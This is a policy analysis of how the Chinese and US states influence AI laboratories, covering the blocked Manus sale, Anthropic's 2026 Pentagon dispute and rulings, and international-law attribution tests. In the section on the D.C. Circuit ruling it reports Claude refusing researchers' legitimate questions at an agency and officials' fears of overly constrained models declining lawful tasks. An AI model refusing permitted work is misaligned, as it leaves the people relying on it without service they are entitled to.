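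Chinese authorities also had practical leverage over Manus. According to *China blocks Meta’s acquisition of Chinese-founded AI startup Manus* (Liu, 2026), the Financial Times reported in March that the authorities had barred two co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving the country during the investigation. The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* reports that a person briefed on the NDRC's thinking told the same newspaper that a finished deal was hard to reverse and that the order was mainly a warning.

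*Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reports that Meta had acted on the order by June, cutting its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus. In August, Manus told users that it was becoming independent again to comply with "regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world" and that some of them might lose data, according to a letter quoted in *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026).

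Beijing reversed the completed sale of Manus even though the company had already moved to Singapore the year before, which officials had not stopped. The order restricted who could own Manus but did not direct what the company built. Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese commentary account, insisted in *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition is not a prohibition on AI companies going abroad* that other companies could still expand overseas.

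It is also unclear how much bargaining preceded the prohibition. The review procedure lets the parties answer questions, change the deal or accept conditions. The Chambers analysis suggests that the prohibition probably followed failed talks, but the published decision does not disclose whether any talks took place.

### Arms of the state or bargaining partners

Nye and Sun come closest to the view that private AI companies are arms of the state in all but name. They argue that companies now practise "proactive alignment", adopting the state's goals before anyone orders them to, and that they learned to do so from the crackdown that began in late 2020. Regulators suspended the listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, and then fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan. The CAC fined Didi, a ride-hailing company, 8 billion yuan after it listed in New York against official wishes.

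Nye and Sun see the results of state direction in developers' decisions. Alibaba announced a 380 billion yuan investment in cloud and AI infrastructure a week after Xi Jinping addressed technology executives in February 2025. Zhipu trained its GLM-5 model entirely on Huawei chips. DeepSeek released its models under a permissive open-source licence well before the government promised support for open-source AI in March 2026.

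Each of these choices also has a commercial explanation. Alibaba could not install AI servers fast enough to meet its customers' orders. Zhipu was on the US Entity List, which made American chips hard to obtain. In DeepSeek's case, the government endorsed the company's strategy a year later and may simply have been copying a successful company. Liang Wenfeng was also wary of state-linked investors early on, which makes it less likely that he designed DeepSeek around the party's wishes.

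Cheng and Lim see more bargaining between officials and companies. They say local officials compete to attract AI companies by relaxing or delaying rules, because a successful industry helps the officials' careers. Wuhan let Baidu run fully driverless taxis commercially in 2022, when China had no national law on liability for accidents. Meituan began commercial drone-delivery trials in Shenzhen in 2021 but received formal approval from the national aviation regulator only in 2023. A company that faces resistance from one part of the state may therefore find support in another.

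Companies also spend money to keep officials friendly. Cheng and Lim cite a study of 6,541 annual observations of Chinese firms from 2007 to 2018, which found that spending on entertainment and donations rose when local leaders changed. This is evidence that companies depend on officials' goodwill and have to work for it, which a branch of the state presumably would not have to do.

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* adds a reason for Beijing to hold back. Chinese officials can compel cooperation more easily than their American counterparts, but they can't order researchers to make discoveries. If a takeover drove away a laboratory's best staff or slowed its work, the laboratory would lose value. The essay calls the resulting approach "state steering" and predicts that Beijing will try tighter licences, compulsory access and direct instructions long before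 expropriation.

The evidence for bargaining has gaps too. Cheng and Lim mostly studied companies that the government designated as champions between 2017 and 2019, in fields such as facial recognition and driverless cars, and only briefly discuss DeepSeek. Their ownership figures are inconsistent, with three champions having state shareholders in the text but five in the table. A city's permission to test drones is also weak evidence of how Beijing would treat a laboratory whose model it considered vital to national security.

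Manus moved abroad and sold itself to an American company in 2025, years after Didi's fine. This is some evidence against the reading that companies have fully absorbed the state's priorities, since open conflicts should then have become rare after the crackdown.

In September 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of secretly passing their users' requests to its Claude models and using the answers for training. Anthropic counted more than 12.1 million such exchanges from DeepSeek over 14 days in July. Some allegedly contained data from a Chinese municipal police system, according to NDTV Profit's *China Probes AI Startups DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Claude Data Routing, Breaches*.

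The CAC then opened an investigation, according to people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. According to The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks*, the regulator summoned all seven Chinese companies that Anthropic had named, then concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot, sending officials to their offices to interview executives and staff. Stan (2026) notes in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* that Alibaba's larger use of Claude is not the focus. The regulator seems to be concerned mainly about Chinese secrets reaching the United States rather than the copying of an American model.

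Anthropic's report comes from a competitor of these companies, and the account of the investigation relies on unnamed sources. If both are accurate, DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of China's best-known laboratories, sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, and the regulator stepped in only after Anthropic published its report. Arms of the state would be unlikely to behave that way. But officials arrived at the laboratories' offices quickly, which shows how little the companies can refuse once the state takes an interest. Both are state-directed, but they make many decisions without orders from the state.

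### Claims about military ties

Deep involvement in defence work would make it much easier to believe that the state directs Chinese laboratories' research. US officials have accused DeepSeek of military ties, and the US government has listed other Chinese technology companies for similar reasons. A Pentagon list names Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, and Cheng and Lim cite a December 2021 Treasury announcement that named eight technology firms as part of China's "military-industrial complex". A listing records the US government's judgment, and outsiders need the evidence behind it to decide how much weight to give it.

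Procurement records are better evidence because they identify a customer and a product. The two contracts that Cheng and Lim examined involve police and a provincial government. They show that Chinese AI companies do security work at home, but neither contract is with the army.

Asianet Newsable's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Reportedly Face China Scrutiny Over Anthropic Claims* describes Anthropic's allegations that DeepSeek relayed to Claude requests from engineers building a case-management system for a city police force, and that Moonshot relayed requests involving footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them near military sites. These claims suggest that people doing police and surveillance work use the two companies' products. They do not show that either company built anything for the police or the army, and the cameras near military sites may belong to the city.

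Anyone, including an army that has never contacted DeepSeek, can download and run the company's open-source models. Proof that Chinese forces used one of these models would therefore not establish that DeepSeek had helped them.

The Cairo Review argues, by contrast, that Chinese laboratories are less involved in defence work than American ones. It finds no evidence that they are deeply involved in China's military industry, whereas the Pentagon and US intelligence agencies use American laboratories' models and Anthropic has placed engineers inside the National Security Agency. The essay cites no sources for its claim about China, and a lack of evidence means less in a country where sensitive contracts may never become public. The claim is plausible for young laboratories such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, which have grown mainly by serving commercial users, but much less so for older companies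 that sell surveillance systems to the police.

### A power that is hard to observe

The Chinese state has the power to command private AI laboratories, and a company that openly defies an order can expect to lose. To that extent, the convergence argument's first premise holds in China. Most documented uses of this power are prohibitions and punishments, and there is far less public evidence of officials ordering a private laboratory to develop a particular model. Enforcing a treaty that banned certain training runs would rely on the power to prohibit and punish, but officials would first have to find out about the runs.

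Outsiders often cannot tell whether the state used its power in a given case. Zhipu may have trained on Huawei chips because someone told it to, because it guessed what officials wanted, or because US restrictions left it few alternatives, and all three would look the same to foreign observers. A foreign government that assumed every such choice was ordered would sometimes blame Beijing for a decision the company made alone, while one that waited for a published order would miss any instructions officials gave in private.

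## Government leverage over US AI laboratories

The leading American AI laboratories are private companies. Unlike the parties to the Manus sale, they can sue if they think officials have exceeded their powers. But they also want defence contracts, security clearances and customers who work for the government. Anthropic's dispute with the government in 2026 showed how much a laboratory can refuse under those conditions. Because the dispute went to court, outsiders can follow it in far more detail than any comparable case in China.

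### Defence contracts and classified work

In July 2025 the Pentagon made agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's two-year agreement covered the use of AI across the department, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in a later lawsuit.

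Anthropic was already a government supplier by then. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it Top Secret clearance to support classified projects. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites an Al Jazeera report that the military used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro.

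A security clearance gives officials leverage over a laboratory, because products built for classified users are worth little without one. It also moves part of the laboratory's work to places that foreign inspectors will find hard to enter.

Anthropic supplied Claude to the Pentagon but learned little about how the Pentagon used it. Once the company hands over a finished model, either to the department or to one of its main contractors, it cannot read the prompts, change the model or shut it down. Its usage policy for military customers is a contractual promise that it cannot enforce technically. This is a problem for the third premise of the convergence argument, that hearing from the developer amounts to hearing from the state. Inspectors who asked Anthropic how the US military uses Claude would learn little beyond what the contract allows.

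### The two uses Anthropic refused

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, a Defense Department AI platform. It told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow the department and its contractors "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic's military terms were already looser than its commercial ones, and permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The company agreed to remove most remaining restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

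Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law was not enough.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objected to a supplier having any say over lawful military operations. On 9 January 2026 he instructed the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, so the demand applied to Anthropic's competitors too. When he met Amodei on 24 February, he called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said the department had many other suppliers who had never raised them.

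Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supply for national defence, to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Several agencies stopped using Claude that day, and the Treasury did so the following Monday. OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon within hours of the break, which probably made Anthropic's refusal easier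 for officials to bear.

### Two laws and two lawsuits

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two laws. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from the department's national-security systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) lets federal agencies exclude a supplier from contracts and subcontracts to reduce supply-chain risks.

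Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. In San Francisco it challenged Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the Section 3252 designation. In Washington it asked the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit to review the FASCSA designation.

On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures before her, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a history of the litigation, reports that the appeals court weighed fairly contained financial harm to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active military conflict.

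The government also retreated from its broadest measure. Justice Department lawyers told Lin that the Section 3252 designation would not stop defence contractors from using Claude in work for other customers, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. They later conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic. But he had never withdrawn his announcement of that ban, and a contractor that ignored it had to consider whether the Pentagon would quietly give its next contract to someone else.

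### The California ruling

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Her central finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public statements.

In a retaliation case, a company must first show that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's actions. Lin relied on the timing and wording of the measures. For about two years the Pentagon had accepted the two restrictions, praised Claude and granted Anthropic high-level clearances. Nobody in the department had recorded a supply-chain concern until the dispute reached the press. In its risk memo, the Pentagon then complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government had to show that it would have taken the same steps if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly, and Lin found that it had not shown this.

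Lin also held that the government had denied Anthropic due process by giving it no chance to reply before the measures took effect. A reply could have corrected a basic error in the memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, which warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. The company has no means of doing this. In court the government argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to install it.

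Lin considered Section 3252 the wrong law in any case. It covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, which she took to mean covert acts, not an open argument about contract terms. The Pentagon also skipped required steps. It did not explain to Congress why milder measures would fail, and Michael provided the risk assessment while negotiating with Anthropic, although the department's rules assign the assessment to its intelligence under secretary.

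On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing a contract. Lin treated this as further evidence that the security rationale was a pretext, because officials do not normally rush to sign a deal with a company they believe may sabotage their weapons.

Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers. The ruling therefore protects a developer that refuses a contract term against some forms of punishment, but not against losing the contract.

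### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, called the prospect of overly constrained models shutting down during military operations "deeply sobering" (quoted in Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority held that Hegseth's decision only had to be reasonable, and that judges should resolve ambiguities in the law in the government's favour where national security is at stake. It also held that FASCSA does not require malice, so a product can be a supply-chain risk because it may fail when needed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought FASCSA, like Section 3252, required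 malicious intent.

The majority found no breach of due process because the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given the company a fair opportunity to contest them. It also rejected the free-speech claim, concluding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its advocacy.

The two courts could both be right about the statutes, since the D.C. Circuit did not dispute Lin's view that Section 3252 requires a bad motive. Their views on speech are much harder to reconcile, because Lin saw the government as making an example of a critic, while the majority saw it as a customer dropping a supplier that would not accept its terms.

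The two courts also interpreted the same incidents differently. The D.C. Circuit gave weight to evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. According to Lin's order, which appears to describe the same episode, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model in 2025, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The appeals court's majority also relied on evidence that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms. In Lin's account, an unnamed executive had questioned one use of Claude in a conversation with a software supplier, and Amodei later confirmed to the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

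These details make the incidents look minor, but the majority's concern doesn't depend on them entirely. A model trained to decline some requests may also decline one that its developer would have allowed, and no contract can rule that out. At the hearing in May, Katsas called the model unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But this argument applies to every large language model. The government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier in itself than its competitors, so Anthropic stood out because the Pentagon didn't trust the company.

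Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon on this point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in the case. He accepts that a company may criticise officials and decline their business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. This uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, but a weaker reason to stop the Treasury from using Claude, as Trump's order did.

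On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had interpreted a law meant for hostile foreign actors so broadly that it could apply to any government contractor. Seventeen former national-security officials supported the request in a brief described in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They warned that developers would avoid adopting safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation.

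The government opposed the request for a rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later the request was still pending. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the court to grant it, because in three major cases since 2018 the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

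The FASCSA exclusion stands for now, but its reach is uncertain. According to Steptoe, the Pentagon needs a formal exclusion order for the exclusion to apply broadly, and it had not posted one by mid-October.

### What the refusal cost

Anthropic behaved like an independent company throughout. It rejected a demand the defence secretary made in person, explained its reasons in public and sued when the government retaliated. The government did not replace Anthropic's managers, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon stop buying Claude but does not oblige Anthropic to supply it on the Pentagon's terms.

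Anthropic estimated that, if all the measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars of its total revenue in 2026. Its agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years, so most of the threatened loss would come from other agencies and from companies that feared for their own government work. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

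These figures come from Anthropic, which was asking a court for protection and had reason to stress the damage. Lin's order also limited the harm from March onwards. On 19 November Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq and raised $81.3 billion, which Adevărul calls the largest sum any company has raised in a listing. Investors evidently did not think that losing the Pentagon would ruin it. Anthropic still fits the description of a state-dependent developer, since it lost customers by refusing and risked losing far more, but it was less dependent than the government may have assumed. A smaller laboratory that sold mainly to defence contractors would have found it much harder to keep refusing.

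The government depended on Anthropic as well. Hegseth told the company that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", and his department gave itself six months to replace it. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced cybersecurity skills, and offered it to government partners. According to news reports cited in the district court's order, the National Security Agency and NASA began to deploy it that month, while White House officials discussed further cooperation with Amodei. Some agencies were therefore adopting Anthropic's newest model for sensitive work while another part of the government defended the company's exclusion as a security measure.

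The Pentagon could decide what it bought and frighten Anthropic's customers, but it did not obtain the contract term it wanted. This counts against the convergence argument's first premise, that the state can make a developer do what it wants. These powers would also do little to enforce an AI treaty, because a supply-chain designation bars a company from selling to the government but does not restrict which models it trains.

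### Access, restrictions and compulsion

An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary arrangement under which developers give the government 30 days' access to new models before release. Officials could learn of a model's dangers in time to act, though usually after the developer has finished the expensive part of training. Enforcing a limit on training runs would require earlier notice.

The arrangement is voluntary, as are the commitments in the White House Accord that several AI companies signed in September, so a developer can legally decline to take part. After the Anthropic dispute, however, its managers might worry about other consequences of declining. The trade associations that supported Anthropic in court said their members feared similar treatment without any prior findings or process. Such fear can pressure developers to join a voluntary scheme much as if it were compulsory.

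The restriction on Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, went further because the government directed it. It applied to the product itself, whereas the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic governs what the military and its suppliers buy. The Fable 5 restriction was a prohibition, like most documented uses of state power over Chinese laboratories. It is also closer to what an AI treaty would require of a government, which is stopping a developer from doing something it wants to do.

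The government could in principle use the Defense Production Act to compel work as well as to limit it. The act lets the president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them before other customers' orders. In October 2023 President Biden used the act's information-gathering powers to make developers report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the threshold that Belfield later proposed for extra scrutiny. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the reporting duty lasted just over a year.

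Carrying out Hegseth's threat would have meant using the act in a less familiar way. Supplying the existing Claude Gov without the two contractual restrictions would have required no engineering from Anthropic. But if Claude then refused some of the newly permitted tasks because of how Anthropic had trained it, the Pentagon would have needed a different model. Anthropic would have had a stronger case in court against an order to build one, because it did not sell such a product.

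Hegseth chose the designation instead, so no court has ruled on how far the act applies to a laboratory's research. As in China, officials would also find it easier to order a model than to get unwilling researchers to do their best work on it.

### Proposals for public stakes

The government could also become a shareholder, as it did with the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 Intel agreed to give the government a stake of about 10% for $8.9 billion, most of which the government had already promised it in grants. The government got no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters, so it gained a financial interest in the company but very little formal power over it. A chief executive may still be reluctant to refuse a request from a large shareholder that also controls export licences.

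Reports in 2026 described a proposal for the government to take a 5% stake in OpenAI. OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the company's board, so 5% of the ordinary shares would not let the government choose a director. A golden share with a veto over model releases would give it much more leverage.

The main argument for public stakes in AI companies is that they would return some of the gains to the public if AI makes a few companies extremely valuable, perhaps partly by replacing workers who now pay taxes. They would do this without Congress having to agree on a new tax. Some supporters also hope for oversight, because a shareholder with information rights could learn about a company's plans before the public did. The Intel deal is a poor model for oversight because it gave the government no information rights.

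The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, objects to state ownership. A government that owned part of OpenAI would have a reason to steer contracts towards it and hinder its competitors, and the Anthropic dispute shows that officials have many ways to do so. Zhang's warning about Beijing's stake in DeepSeek would apply too, since the government would lose money whenever it delayed one of OpenAI's models on safety grounds.

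The objection to government shareholding is strongest when the government holds a large stake in a single company. A small holding in every major developer, managed by an independent fund, would give officials less reason to pick a favourite. But the government would still have an interest in the whole industry's profits, which a treaty that slowed AI development would reduce.

### Soft nationalisation

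Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis predicted something like these events two years before most of them happened. In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), they argued that the US government was unlikely to take over AI laboratories outright. They expected *soft nationalisation*, in which the government uses many separate policies to extend its control in steps as its security concerns grow, while the companies remain in private hands.

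Much of the forecast has proved accurate. By late 2026 the government had used contracts, clearances, a supply-chain designation, early access to models and a directed restriction on one model, without owning a leading laboratory. If it bought a small passive stake in OpenAI, it would gain another source of leverage without making the company state-owned.

The Anthropic dispute fits the idea of soft nationalisation less well. Soft nationalisation is supposed to bring a laboratory closer to the state, but the designation pushed Anthropic away, and a laboratory with no defence contracts has less to lose the next time officials make a demand. The government's actions also seem too inconsistent to be part of a plan for control. It threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security in February, designated it a risk in March and discussed cooperation with it in April.

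The courts also disagree about the motive. Cheng and Katzke expected security concerns to drive the growth of state control, and the D.C. Circuit's majority understood the Pentagon's decision as driven by such concerns. If Lin is right that officials were retaliating against a critic, the episode is better evidence of how officials can misuse their leverage than of a steady growth of state control.

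A single refusal may also make American laboratories look more independent than they are. The public knows a great deal about Anthropic because it refused and then sued, which forced the government to hand over its emails and memos. A laboratory that accepted the "any lawful use" clause would have left no such record, and outsiders would find its motives as hard to determine as Zhipu's reasons for using Huawei chips.

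## When international law treats a firm's acts as the state's

If a company trains a model above a limit that its government has accepted, other governments can complain to that government, which may reply that the company acted alone. Whether this reply works depends largely on *attribution*, the legal treatment of a person's or company's act as the act of a state. The second premise of the convergence argument, that a state-controlled developer's acts are the state's, is legally true only when those acts can be attributed to the state. The tests for attribution come from disputes over militias, oil companies, banks and builders, and most are narrower than the everyday idea of state control.

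### Organs, delegated powers and instructions

The main rules are in the Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts. The International Law Commission (ILC), a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted them in 2001 with a detailed commentary. Courts apply the central articles as customary law, although the Articles are not a treaty. Articles 4, 5 and 8 matter most for AI developers.

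Article 4 covers state organs, which include ministries, courts, police forces, and provincial and city governments. Anything an organ does in its official capacity is an act of the state, even if the activity is commercial. A state cannot avoid this by giving the organ a separate legal identity under its own law. If a laboratory inside a Chinese city government trained a model, that would therefore be China's act, even if nobody in the central government knew about it. The rule is less certain to cover a public research body with its own legal identity, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, because the body would count as an organ only if it actually functioned as part of the government.

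Under Article 7, a state is responsible for the acts of its organs even when officials exceed their authority or ignore their orders, as long as they act in an official capacity. In the Caire case of 1929, two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French national, failed, took him to their barracks and shot him. A claims commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had used their status and the means that came with it. By the same rule, if the director of a ministry laboratory started a training run against the minister's written orders, the run would still count as an act of the state.

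Article 5 covers bodies outside the government that domestic law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a private security firm that runs a prison. Their conduct is an act of the state only when they are using that authority. The ILC's example is a railway company with police powers, whose policing is an act of the state but whose ticket sales are not. The size of the state's shareholding does not decide whether Article 5 applies. If a Chinese law appointed China Telecom to approve other companies' models, its approvals would be acts of China under Article 5, but training its own TeleChat models would not.

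The International Law Commission left "governmental authority" undefined because its meaning varies with a society's history and traditions. Training AI models is hard to classify as an exercise of governmental authority while private companies do most of it. If a country's law reserved the largest training runs for a few appointed developers, the country would have a weaker claim that those runs were ordinary business.

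Article 8 covers private people and companies that act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough, but it has to relate to the particular act that broke international law.

The commentary applies this to state-owned companies. International law generally treats a company as separate from its owners, so a company's acts don't become the state's just because the state founded it or holds its shares. The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, which hears disputes arising from the 1979 revolution, followed this approach when Iran's national oil company seized property. It did not attribute the seizure to Iran, because there was no proof that Iran had used its ownership to direct the seizure. In other cases the tribunal attributed a company's conduct to the state because the state had used its ownership or control to bring about a particular result.

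A company can therefore be state-owned for economic purposes without acting for the state in law. *State responsibility for acts of SOEs* (Bekker, 2023) quotes a definition from UNCTAD, the UN trade and development body, that includes companies in which a government has a controlling interest through a significant minority stake. Sber easily meets this definition. But to attribute a training run at Sber to Russia under Article 8, other states would have to show more than ownership, such as evidence that the finance ministry ordered it.

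Even if the state gave an order, the breach may not count as the state's act if the order did not mention the limit. Officials are more likely to tell a laboratory to match its foreign rivals within a year than to tell it to break a treaty. According to the commentary, a state that gives lawful instructions does not generally bear the risk that someone will carry them out unlawfully. The breach must be incidental to the task, not clearly beyond it. Other governments would have a good case that it was incidental if the laboratory could meet the target only with a training run above the limit, and a weaker case if the staff had simply chosen the quickest method.

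Under Article 11, a firm's act also counts as the state's if the government later acknowledges and adopts it. A government that took possession of a forbidden model and defended the training run as national policy would risk having the run attributed to the state, though one that kept quiet probably would not.

### Effective control and overall control

International courts have disagreed about how much control a state must have over a group before the group's acts count as the state's. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held the United States responsible for financing and helping the contras, rebels at war with Nicaragua's government, but not for everything the contras did. For the contras' violations of humanitarian law to count as American acts, Nicaragua had to prove that the United States had *effective control* of the operations in which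 the violations occurred. The contras' heavy dependence on American money and the United States' general power over them were not enough.

In 1999 the appeals chamber of the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a looser test, *overall control*, in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb on trial for war crimes. This test requires a state to take part in planning and supervising an armed group's military operations, in addition to financing and equipping the group, but not to direct each act. The ILC's commentary notes that the tribunal was deciding which rules of war applied to an individual defendant, not whether Yugoslavia was responsible as a state.

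The ICJ returned to the question in *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), which concerned the killing of more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men at Srebrenica in July 1995. The court found that the government in Belgrade had given the Bosnian Serbs considerable military and financial support, and that withdrawing it would have greatly limited their options. It still declined to attribute the genocide to Serbia, but found that Serbia had breached its separate duty to prevent genocide, which does not require attribution.

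The court first considered whether the Bosnian Serb forces were organs of Serbia in fact, if not in law. *State Responsibility for Acts of Non State Actors* describes this as a test of whether the group depends completely on the state and the state controls it. If the forces had met the test, everything they did in that role would have been Serbia's act. But the Bosnian Serb leaders had sometimes disagreed with Belgrade about strategy, which the court took as evidence of some real independence. Anthropic would clearly fail the test, because it refused a demand from the defence secretary and sued him. DeepSeek would probably fail it too, because its founder long kept state-linked investors out.

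The court then applied the effective-control test and found no proof that Serbia had instructed or directed the massacre. It rejected overall control as a test of state responsibility because that test would make states responsible for too much conduct that was not their own.

For an AI developer, the choice between effective and overall control could decide the case. If officials helped to plan and supervise a laboratory's work in general, a court that accepted overall control might attribute any of the laboratory's training runs to the state, whereas the effective-control test requires evidence that the state controlled that particular run. In a dispute between states, the court would most likely apply effective control, because the ICJ is the main court for such disputes and has applied that test twice. The overall-control test, which comes from Tadić, was designed for organised armed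 groups, so a court would have to extend it to cover a company.

A large state company makes thousands of decisions that no official ever sees, which is a good reason to attach responsibility to particular acts and not to the whole firm. If one instruction from a ministry made the company part of the state for all purposes, the government would also have to answer for the company's faulty products and unsafe buildings abroad. The drawback is that officials can fund a laboratory, choose its managers and set its goals without making the state responsible, as long as they do not direct the unlawful act.

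Attribution is also hard to prove. In the Srebrenica case, the ICJ required "fully conclusive" evidence of it, a standard the court reserves for charges of exceptional gravity. A complaint about a training run would presumably need less, but the complaining state would still have to prove its case. Serbia refused to produce some documents in full, and the court granted neither of Bosnia's requests for unedited copies. A government that suspected Beijing of secretly telling Zhipu to exceed a limit would have the same problem, because the best evidence would be in Chinese files.

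### Chinese state enterprises at the WTO

Trade lawyers have had to classify Chinese state enterprises because World Trade Organization (WTO) rules restrict subsidies from "a government or any public body". The rules also cover private bodies that a government entrusts or directs to provide a subsidy. In several investigations, the US Commerce Department found that Chinese makers of goods such as steel pipe and off-road tyres were buying cheap materials from state-owned suppliers. It treated the suppliers as public bodies because the Chinese government owned most of their shares. The United States imposed duties to offset the subsidy.

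China challenged this in a case called DS379. According to IELP Blog's *The Appellate Body Report in DS379 (US-AD/CVD)* (2011), a WTO panel sided with the United States, in effect treating all state enterprises as public bodies because the government controlled them through ownership. In 2011 the Appellate Body, then the WTO's highest court, reversed the panel. It held that a public body must possess, exercise or be vested with governmental authority, and that a government's majority shareholding does not even prove that it meaningfully controls a company's conduct.

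However, an enterprise can have governmental authority without a statute granting it. An investigator may infer that an enterprise exercises such authority if there are many formal signs of state control and evidence that the government has used that control in a meaningful way. The Appellate Body rejected the Commerce Department's findings on the suppliers, which rested on ownership, but accepted its findings on state-owned banks. The evidence about the banks included a Chinese law directing them to lend under the guidance of the state's industrial policy.

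The Appellate Body considered its test close to the ILC's Article 5, but noted that the subsidy rules depend on the type of entity as well as its conduct, while the ILC rules depend only on the conduct. Once an investigator has shown that an enterprise is a public body, its loans or sales can count as the government's without proof that an official ordered each one. If an AI treaty had a similar rule, inspectors would not need to find a government order for each of such an enterprise's training runs.

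Other governments took part in the case and disagreed about how much ownership should matter. Canada argued that a narrow test would let a government escape the rules by handing its work to companies it controlled. Brazil objected that ordinary share trading could make a listed company public one day and private the next. Sber is an extreme example, because Russia holds its majority by a single share. The European Union thought a high level of state ownership could be decisive, depending partly on how far the company cooperated with investigators.

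The United States never accepted the ruling. In a later objection that WITA reproduces, it argued that the agreed text does not mention governmental authority and that the test misses "a potentially vast number" of government-controlled entities. This was one of the complaints about the Appellate Body that led the United States to block new appointments, and the body stopped hearing appeals in December 2019.

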